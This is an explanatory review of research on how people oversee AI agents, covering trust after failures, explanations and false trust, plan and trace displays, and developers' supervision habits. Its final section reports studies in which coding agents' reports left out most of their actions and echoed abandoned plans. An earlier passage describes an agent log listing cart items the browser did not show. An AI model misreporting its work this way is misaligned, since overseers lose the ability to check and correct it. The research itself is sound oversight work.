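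How people judge an AI system may depend on which tasks it fails as well as how often it fails. An agent that misreads a one-line invoice looks worse than one that misreads a long invoice in two currencies, because people expect anyone who fails at an easy job to fail at harder ones. But AI systems often fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people judged an AI system less accurate when its errors were on easy tasks.

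In the researchers' own experiment, half the participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams and half on the most complex. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A separate questionnaire on how useful people expected AI to be did show a small effect. The researchers suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if it is clear enough to learn.

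### Recovery after a failure

After a failure, even a rational observer's estimate of an agent's accuracy recovers slowly. After the wrong invoice in the example above, the clerk needs to see nine correct ones in a row before she expects 90% accuracy again. If she had expected 99% accuracy, she would need to see 99 correct invoices in a row. This assumes that the agent hasn't changed. If the vendor has fixed the fault, both the old failure and the old successes are weaker evidence about the new version.

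Someone who abandons a system after a failure stops collecting evidence about it, so a mistaken loss of trust can last indefinitely. Someone who trusts a system too much may find out if its errors come to light. Running the agent in parallel with a person avoids the first problem because the company keeps comparing their results. The experiment by Filiz and colleagues suggests that such comparisons can restore people's trust. But the forecasters in 2015 received feedback on their own performance and the model's 15 times in a row, and it didn't persuade them.

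Explanations can work faster, but in the camouflage experiments they raised trust in aids that didn't deserve it. A useful explanation helps the clerk predict the next failure. If the vendor tells her that the agent uses yesterday's exchange rates, she can hold back foreign invoices and let the rest through. If the vendor tells her only that the invoice was unusual, she may feel reassured without knowing what to check. An apology may also reassure her, but if nothing else changes, the agent will keep making the mistake at the same rate.

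### How to show a record

A single accuracy figure can leave out what the clerk needs to know. The table below gives a hypothetical record for 1,000 invoices that the agent and the company's clerks processed separately.

| Invoice type | Invoices | Agent's errors | Clerks' errors | Agent's losses | Clerks' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, known supplier | 900 | 9 | 18 | $900 | $1,800 |
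| Foreign currency | 80 | 20 | 4 | $8,000 | $1,600 |
| New supplier | 20 | 1 | 2 | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 24 | $38,900 | $4,400 |

The agent makes half as many errors as the clerks on domestic invoices from known suppliers. If the company gives the agent those invoices and leaves the rest to the clerks, it can expect 15 errors and $3,500 in losses, which is better than either could do alone. The totals alone would lead the company to keep its clerks and drop the agent.

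Of these choices, showing the human error rate has the most direct evidence. Yin and colleagues showed each person their score beside the model's, and people seem to have used the comparison. Irlenbusch recommends giving users evidence of how an AI system performs compared with realistic alternatives, including human judgement. The review also cites work by Dargnies and colleagues in which managers overestimated their own hiring skill and delegated more to an algorithm after feedback on their own errors. The forecasting studies suggest that a series of individual results may be less persuasive than a total, but they didn't compare the two formats.

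Lee and See advise showing how performance varies with circumstances, which implies breaking down a system's record by task type. The diagram experiment tested this only indirectly, because it varied which tasks the tool failed on but didn't compare a record divided by difficulty with an overall score. Participants' bids barely depended on which tasks the tool failed on, so a breakdown might need to make the pattern obvious before people acted on it.

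Counts matter because 95% could mean 19 correct invoices out of 20 or 1,900 out of 2,000, and the second is much stronger evidence. Yin and colleagues always gave the claimed accuracy as a percentage, so their experiments don't show whether people would have trusted a claim more knowing it came from 500 cases. They cite an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues in which people chose between models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The size of the data set used to build the model was one of the features that influenced people most. People may therefore notice a count, but they could mistake a large amount of training data for a long record of good work.

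The severity of errors changes the decision about new suppliers in the table. The agent made one error and the clerks made two, but the agent's error cost $30,000. Chevrier and colleagues found that people delegate according to expected payoffs, which is a reason to show losses in money as well as the number of errors. They studied forecasts, though, where every error had a known price. In accounts, somebody has to estimate how a late payment affects a supplier's goodwill, and one very large loss among 20 invoices is weak evidence of how often such losses will happen.

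## Do explanations help people tell correct AI answers from wrong ones?

The clerk can learn from a track record how often the invoice agent is right, but not whether it is right about the invoice in front of her. An explanation might help her check that invoice. If the agent recommends payment because the goods arrived on 3 March, she can look for the delivery note. If there isn't one, she knows something is wrong.

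An explanation can increase a reviewer's trust in an agent, lead the reviewer to accept more of its recommendations, or improve the reviewer's discrimination, the ability to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. It can have one of these effects without the others. For example, an explanation that led a reviewer to accept more invoices, both right and wrong, would not make the reviewer better at telling them apart. The experiments that separate these effects most clearly used single answers, not displays of an agent's plan and steps.

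### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. This is weak on the scale they use, though they sometimes call it moderate, and explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results also differed between studies by much more than chance would produce. The spread implies that the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.4.

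Most of the studies covered older kinds of AI, such as decision trees and image classifiers, rather than systems that write their own explanations in fluent prose. Two-thirds measured trust with surveys, so the pooled figure is weak evidence of whether people followed the systems' advice.

Who people believe made a tool can matter more to their trust than an explanation of how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. A detailed account of the calculations made little difference to them. They trusted the tool largely because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a company looking for profit. Lee and See call this basis for trust "purpose".

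### Acceptance and discrimination

In 2021, before chatbots became common, an experiment by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite this result in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* and report their own experiment on the kinds of explanation that language models now produce.

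The researchers recruited high school graduates to judge a model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight problems, four of which the model had answered wrongly, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, which is the text the model wrote while working towards its answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth group saw an argument for the answer, which a different model had written afterwards, and the fifth saw that model's arguments both for and against the answer.

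Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

With reasoning traces, for example, participants accepted 75 of 100 right answers and 54 of 100 wrong ones, so 54 of the 129 answers they accepted were wrong, a false trust rate of 41.9%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust |
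|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The gap between those two acceptance rates was as wide as with two-sided arguments. They also write in the introduction that traces increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their results it fell from 47.3% to 41.9%. The results for one-sided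 arguments fit the conclusion a little better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by about four points, but acceptance of right ones rose by almost 14.

The experiment is too small to settle the matter. Each condition had only about 100 wrong answers, so the 95% confidence interval for the share that people accepted with a trace runs from 44% to 63%. The researchers tested each condition statistically only against the two-sided arguments, so they never compared traces with the answer alone. People accepted significantly more wrong answers with the one-sided argument than with the two-sided ones, and their judgments were significantly less accurate with the answer alone than with the two-sided arguments. Everyone saw the same four of the eight problems. Separate results for those four would have allowed a comparison unaffected by differences in difficulty, but the paper doesn't report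 them.

If traces and two-sided arguments really produce the rates in the table, the better choice depends on how often the system is wrong. In the experiment it was wrong half the time, and the two did equally well. Suppose the clerk reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and accepts right and wrong ones at the same rates as the participants. With two-sided arguments she accepts about 47 wrong recommendations, compared with 54 with traces, but she also rejects about 66 more right ones. Two-sided arguments are then better only if a wrong payment does more than about nine times as much harm as a needless delay. In practice, someone who knew that the agent was usually right would probably accept more recommendations, both right and wrong.

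The same example shows a weakness of the false-trust measure. With traces, false trust would be 54 out of 729, or about 7%, compared with 42% in the experiment, although the clerk would be no better than the participants at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The measure helps estimate how many approved invoices are faulty, but judging an explanation requires both acceptance rates.

### Explanations that feel helpful

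After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards, with no record of how the first model reached its answer. Whether a trace faithfully reflects a model's reasoning is a separate question.

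People also judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful, and 56% of their judgements of those answers were correct. They accepted 36% of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful, and 67% of those judgements were correct. An unhelpful trace may have been a weak sign that the answer was wrong. The published percentages imply that 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful traces, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

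People who said they already knew the answer judged 80% of answers correctly when they saw the answer alone, and 62% with two-sided arguments. There were probably few such cases, because the researchers had chosen problems that participants were unlikely to be able to solve. People who thought they might solve the problem given time did better with two-sided arguments (64% correct) than with the answer alone (47%).

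### The cost of checking

According to the leading account, an explanation helps when it makes checking the answer less work than redoing the task (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*; Fok and Weld, 2024, *In Search of Verifiability*). Fok and Weld conclude that explanations rarely enable a person and an AI system to do better together than either would alone.

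A simple calculation shows why cost matters. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *p* the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the share of errors the check would catch, and *L* the loss from accepting an error. Checking is worthwhile if

c < p × d × L

Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, an error costs $40, and the clerk's time costs 50 cents a minute. Redoing an invoice catches every error, which saves $4 on average, but it takes ten minutes, or $5 of her time. She would do better to accept the recommendation unchecked. If the explanation points her to the right line of the purchase order and the delivery note, she can check the invoice in two minutes, for $1. Even if she then catches only three-quarters of the errors, the check saves $3 on average, which is more than it costs. An explanation about the supplier's good reputation doesn't help her check the invoice, however convincing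 it is.

The exam problems fit this account fairly well. Checking a page of calculus takes nearly as much knowledge as writing it, so even with the best explanations, people accepted almost half of the wrong answers. But the account doesn't easily explain why two-sided arguments might help, since these gave people more to read without making the answer easier to check. In one published example, the answer was right, and the case against it listed mistakes that someone could make on this kind of problem, not mistakes the model had made. Such arguments may work by making people more suspicious in general. If so, people would also reject more right answers than they would with a one-sided argument, as happened in the experiment.

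### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources are one way to make AI answers easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI assistant answered each question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

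| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When the assistant gave neither an explanation nor sources, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than with its right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the assistant's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Even with sources, people's judgments were only slightly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing.

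Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions that might expose an error. When the assistant was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after seeing only the answer, compared with 28% after also seeing an explanation.

Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. One explanation put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The finding fits the view that explanations help when they make answers easier to check, because a reader can spot such a contradiction without looking anything up. A reader gets no such clue from an agent that is wrong but consistent. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction,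 and the researchers hadn't planned them, so the result may partly reflect those three questions.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, but clicking could account for the whole effect of the sources. Without explanations, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points and 28% of people clicked, so clicking would explain the drop if a little over a third of those who clicked changed their answers. The paper suggests that the links may have helped more by looking credible than through what they contained. However, credible-looking links should also have made wrong answers more convincing, and agreement with those fell.

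### Evidence beside the answer

In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues made checking even easier by putting the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open with a click, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation.

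Overall, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to either rate. The figures were 76% and 39% with reasons for the verdict, and 73% and 36% without an explanation. Participants liked the explanations and rated them as helpful, but again this didn't lead to better decisions.

Most people (64%) opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations partly replaced reading. In the group without them, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had them. Reading less did no measurable harm here, perhaps because one document was often enough. People who trusted the system more also said they used the evidence less often, although the link was fairly weak.

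Every group had the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much it improved decisions. Participants also had up to five minutes per claim and were told to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. A clerk with 200 invoices to clear might open far fewer documents. Still, the contrast with the links suggests a simple improvement would be to show her the purchase order and delivery note next to the agent's recommendation instead of making her search for them.

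### How often people check in practice

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied real chatbot conversations rather than an experiment, where participants know that someone is studying their judgement. The conversations, the latest from October 2025, were with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They used a language model to classify how people replied to 368,644 answers containing a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of cases, and carried on without visibly questioning it in the rest.

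The true rate of checking could be higher, because users may have looked things up elsewhere or clicked on links, and the transcripts don't record either. It could also be lower, because the researchers could only study answers that drew a reply, which left out everyone who read an answer and closed the window. The users had also chosen to share or contribute their conversations, so they may not be typical.

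The rate of questioning also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than help with writing (5%). A wrong technical instruction often fails as soon as someone tries it, so these users may simply have had more errors to complain about.

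The chatbots rarely made their answers easy to check. Biswas and Lin found that 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. Some answers were wrongly counted as appealing to authority, and some links may have been lost when the companies exported the conversations. After allowing for the wrongly counted answers, the researchers estimate that appeals to authority still outnumbered web addresses by at least ten to one. Such appeals can make an answer more persuasive without making it easier to check.

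### Explaining only when trust is low

If explanations mainly make people more likely to accept an AI's answers, they may be most useful to people who accept too few of them. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

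The doctors' trust affected whether they accepted the assistant's diagnoses. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct ones, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then compared three policies: never explaining, always explaining, and giving a supporting explanation only when the participant's last trust rating was 4 or below. At those moments of low trust, the selective policy reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% compared with never explaining, and improved final decisions by 10% to 19%. Always explaining didn't bring similar gains, and it made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always got explanations saw many misleading ones and so trusted the explanations less. When their trust wasn't low, the doctors, and members of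 the public whose assistant overstated its confidence, also seemed to rely too much on constant explanations.

When participants' trust was high, the researchers instead gave reasons why the assistant might be wrong, which reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. A ten-second pause before the final choice, with no new information, also reduced overreliance. Some of the benefit of supporting explanations may therefore have come from the wait, because participants who saw one had to wait 15 seconds before deciding.

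The method would be hard to use at work. It depended on people rating their trust after every problem, and the researchers couldn't accurately infer trust from behaviour alone. The participants also learned the right answer each time, whereas the clerk may wait months to hear about a bad payment. Each comparison involved only 20 or 30 people per policy.

Responding to low trust without asking whether it is justified is also risky. The simulated assistant was right 64% to 71% of the time, so people who dismissed it were often turning down good advice. But if the clerk distrusts an agent because it really is bad at foreign invoices, she could abandon a sound judgement after reading a well-written argument for paying one. Dzindolet and colleagues similarly found that their explanations restored trust in aids that didn't deserve it. A safer policy would consider the agent's record on that type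 of invoice as well as the clerk's opinion of the agent.

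## Does seeing an agent's plan and steps help people supervise it?

Most current agents display some of the many choices they make on the way to a result. Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that carries out tasks in a web browser, is fairly typical. It writes a plan before it starts, then describes each action as it happens, next to a live view of the browser. Afterwards the descriptions remain as an action trace, with screenshots and short comments, and the agent adds a summary with its final answer.

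These displays support different decisions. If the invoice agent worked this way, the clerk could use the plan to decide whether to let it start, when its approach would still be very easy to change. The live steps would help her decide whether to interrupt. She could use the trace to decide whether to accept the finished work and, if something was wrong, to find the step where it happened. The summary, if accurate, would mainly help her decide whether to open the trace.

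### Plans that look complete

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people do better when they take part in an agent's planning, its execution or both. In the study, 248 people recruited online used an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, from setting alarms to exchanging currency. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent started, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

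On average, involving people made little difference to success. The agent got the right result in 54% of tasks when people could neither edit the plan nor correct actions, 47% when they could only edit the plan, 53% when they could only correct actions and 56% when they could do both. These differences could be due to chance, but involvement helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The plan for setting alarms was correct from the start, and success on that task was 89% to 95% when people couldn't edit the plan and 75% to 82% when they could. When the agent planned a trip to Japan, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, being able to correct actions raised success on that task from 6% to 23%.

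The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was calibrated 50% or 51% of the time in all four groups. Since half the agent's original plans were flawed, someone who trusted them all would also score 50%. The published figures imply that people who couldn't edit the plans trusted flawed and flawless ones equally often, about 87% of the time.

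The table gives the results for people who could change neither the plan nor the actions.

| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Flawless | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Flawless | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Flawless | 81% | 6% |

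The table also shows a weakness in the measure, which can disagree with how the task turned out. It counted trusting the credit card plan as a mistake, although the agent usually paid the bill correctly, and trusting the Japan plan as good judgement, although the trip almost always went wrong. But people do no better if we judge them by results. They trusted the currency plan, which always failed, as readily as the flight plan, which almost always worked.

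The currency plan shows how a careful reader can miss a flaw. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 US dollars. Step 1 was to log in, and step 2 was to carry out both transactions, with separate sub-steps for each. The plan covered the whole request, but the agent turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The fix was to split step 2 in two. Although a tutorial had explained the format, only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got the right result. People who could only correct the agent's actions had no way to add the missing step, and all of them failed.

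He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant mostly left the plans unchanged because "they looked fine". Even when the plan was flawless, the agent produced wrong results in 235 of 717 runs, mostly because it filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action.

Taking part also required more mental effort and made people less confident, and it did not make them better at telling good plans from bad. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a far weaker model than current agents use, so its success rates are out of date. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but its plans would probably look at least as plausible.

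### Pausing at every step

A plan only predicts what an agent will do, so people might learn more by reviewing the work as it happens. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses at each significant change to explain it, show the formula and affected cells, and let the user ask a question or make a correction. Sixteen people did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

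Participants understood PISTA's work better. When they explained what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.4 relevant points, compared with 2.9 for the other version. They also felt more in control and said they trusted PISTA more. But they met 53% of the task requirements with PISTA and 50% with the other version. One participant trusted PISTA enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking.

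Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them. Their results suggest that taking part helps people understand the work, but don't show that it improves the quality of the spreadsheets. With only 16 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

### What people miss in a trace

People who use an agent to save time often want to do something else while it works, then review the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used the agent Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together were wrong on one of nine pizza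 orders, five of 10 recipe searches, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

The mistakes were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them ended up with the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents can get a different price. Two people noticed that, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items added to the cart when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log.

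Most participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked at it only if the final answer seemed odd. That strategy misses an estimated price, because it looks as plausible as a real one. The study establishes that such errors get past experienced users and suggests why. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because it had only twelve participants and the researchers chose tasks on which the agent sometimes failed.

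### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers had found their own ways of supervising agents, and put in much of the effort before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, split large jobs into small ones and negotiated over the plan. One developer would write the crucial piece of code himself if the agent's plan kept missing the point.

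The developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who looked at its logs usually skimmed them. They were more likely to notice indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. This may help explain why experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, since people can spot a stuck agent without following its steps. Some of the developers also found it hard to correct an agent once it had gone wrong. One said he had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

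The developers did most of their checking afterwards, and they relied on shortcuts. Several assumed that the agent had done what its plan described. One read the plan and objected to anything he disliked, but said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." This is risky because an agent can fail even when its plan is flawless, as happened 235 times in the earlier experiment, although current agents probably follow their plans more reliably.

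Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. One pointed out that test results are much easier to review than code. Relying on test results works only if the tests cover the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks in which the agent's code sometimes passed the visible checks but contained a hidden fault. Participants fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases, although they had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

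Developers tended to trust the agent most in areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought it "looked legit", but the review gave little protection because he couldn't judge the code.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can examine everything an agent produces. How closely developers looked also depended on the stakes. One let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small jobs, which are easier to check at the end. People who give agents work lasting hours may need to monitor it more closely.

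### Short displays and long traces

Researchers were studying transparency in human-machine work long before agents wrote their own commentary. In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed an influential model with three levels. At the first level, a display shows the operator what the system is doing and trying to achieve. The second level adds the system's reasons, and the third adds the predicted outcome. For example, if a system recommended sending a particular drone to a target, the display might show the proposed route, then the speed and fuel figures behind the choice, then the expected arrival time.

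Experiments with transparent displays have often found benefits. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants managed missions for uninhabited vehicles by accepting or rejecting automated advice. With a more transparent display, they made more accurate decisions, took less time and felt less burdened. However, Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. It may still help in some settings.

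Even the positive results may not apply to an agent's trace. The older displays were usually short, and each fact had a fixed place, so operators could learn where to look. In a trace, the important fact may be in any of dozens of steps. The designers of the older displays had also decided in advance which facts mattered, whereas a language model writes the comments in a trace as it works and may leave out an important assumption or describe an action wrongly, as in the pizza order. The operators also typically judged one recommendation at a time, while someone reviewing a trace has to judge a series of actions that depend on one another.

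Reading a trace also demands sustained attention. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention* (2025) reports an experiment in which greater transparency led to more accurate use of automation only among people who were better at controlling their attention. If that is true of compact displays, long traces may help even fewer people.

### Process or requirements

If a full trace is too long to read, a designer has to choose what to highlight. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of condensing the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct and could always consult the full trace.

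| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants caught the fewest wrong answers with the flowchart, and their comments suggest a reason. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart can show that the agent opened the right website without showing that it read the wrong line there. But the percentages for wrong answers imply only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23 for the three displays, and each display came with different tasks, so the specification may have led because its tasks were easier.

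The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged answers with both the standard trace and a redesigned display, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the two. The new display put the specification below the trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant a requirement was met, a yellow question mark meant the evidence was missing, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement.

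People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the standard trace. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from accepting two more right answers.

Confidence changed more. On a seven-point scale, participants' average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 with the standard trace to 4.8 with the new display. For right answers, it fell from 5.1 to 4.7, so participants using the new display were about equally sure of both. A reviewer who rechecks whatever she feels unsure about would therefore be less likely to recheck the wrong answers.

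The study had only twelve participants, too few to settle any of these questions. The effect on accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could make people moderately worse at the task or much better. The interval for the time saved in finding errors also includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats judgements by the same person as if they came from different people. The study gives designers a reason to test for false confidence, but it doesn't establish how large the problem is.

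The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to it. They prepared the display by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A tick is quicker to read than a screenshot, but it may discourage people from opening the screenshot. Software that filled in the list automatically could add its own mistakes.

Leaving out the process causes different problems. Participants in the second study consulted the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the linked summary. Some said a list of requirements gave them no sense of how the agent had reached its answer. Seeing the process can also expose errors directly. One participant found a mistake by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required.

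Which display is better for the clerk depends on her task. To approve a payment, she mostly needs to see the requirements, the evidence for each one, and a clear mark where the agent found none. She also needs to see the agent's assumptions, such as which day's exchange rate it used. She needs to see the agent's steps if she is trying to find out why it keeps misreading foreign invoices.

Even a good list of requirements covers only what somebody thought to include. For the $45,000 invoice, a list based on the outdated procedure would have shown every requirement as met. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted to see what an agent had failed to find and which options it had passed over. A display that also listed warnings the agent had seen but not acted on would have shown the clerk the flag in the supplier's record.

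## How much of an agent's work does its own report reveal?

When an agent finishes a job, it usually writes a short account of what it did. People often rely on this report when deciding whether to accept the work, so the agent supplies much of the evidence they use to judge it. If an invoice agent reports "All 40 invoices matched, no problems found", a clerk can't tell from this whether the agent opened the delivery notes.

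### Comparing reports with logs

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares what coding agents reported with what they had done. It uses SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. The study examines the agent's plan, its final message to the user, and a log of its tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command, with 355,942 calls across all the sessions. The software that runs the agent records these calls automatically, so the agent doesn't write the log.

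To measure how much the reports left out, the researchers matched each claim in a report to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions without a match:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to / all actions in the log)

Suppose the invoice agent takes 44 actions and its report mentions four of them: opening the invoice, looking up the supplier, comparing the amounts and posting the payment. Omission is 1 − 4/44, or about 91%. The average across 5,115 sessions was 90.6%, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average.

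Agents' reports had an omission rate only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, so a brief report is only a weak sign that something went wrong.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each report without the log and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored each list from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines accuracy and completeness. The average score was 0.20, and they conclude that a reader could recover about a fifth of what the agent did.

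Both results depend heavily on how long the report is compared with the log. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions. A report that correctly listed four actions would score about 0.13 against a log of 59, close to the median score of 0.14. The scores show that the reports were much shorter than the logs, but not that the reports were poor summaries.

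### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often departed from their plans, dropping an average of 28% of the planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the agents' reports described what they had planned or what they had done. They turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of action types. For each report, they calculated the share of its steps that appeared in the same order in the plan, then subtracted the share that appeared in the same order in the log.

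Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run a test, but does only the first two. If it reports all three steps, all of them appear in the plan but only two appear in the log, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

The median score was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work. But scores tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The reports of agents that departed most usually resembled the plan more than the work.

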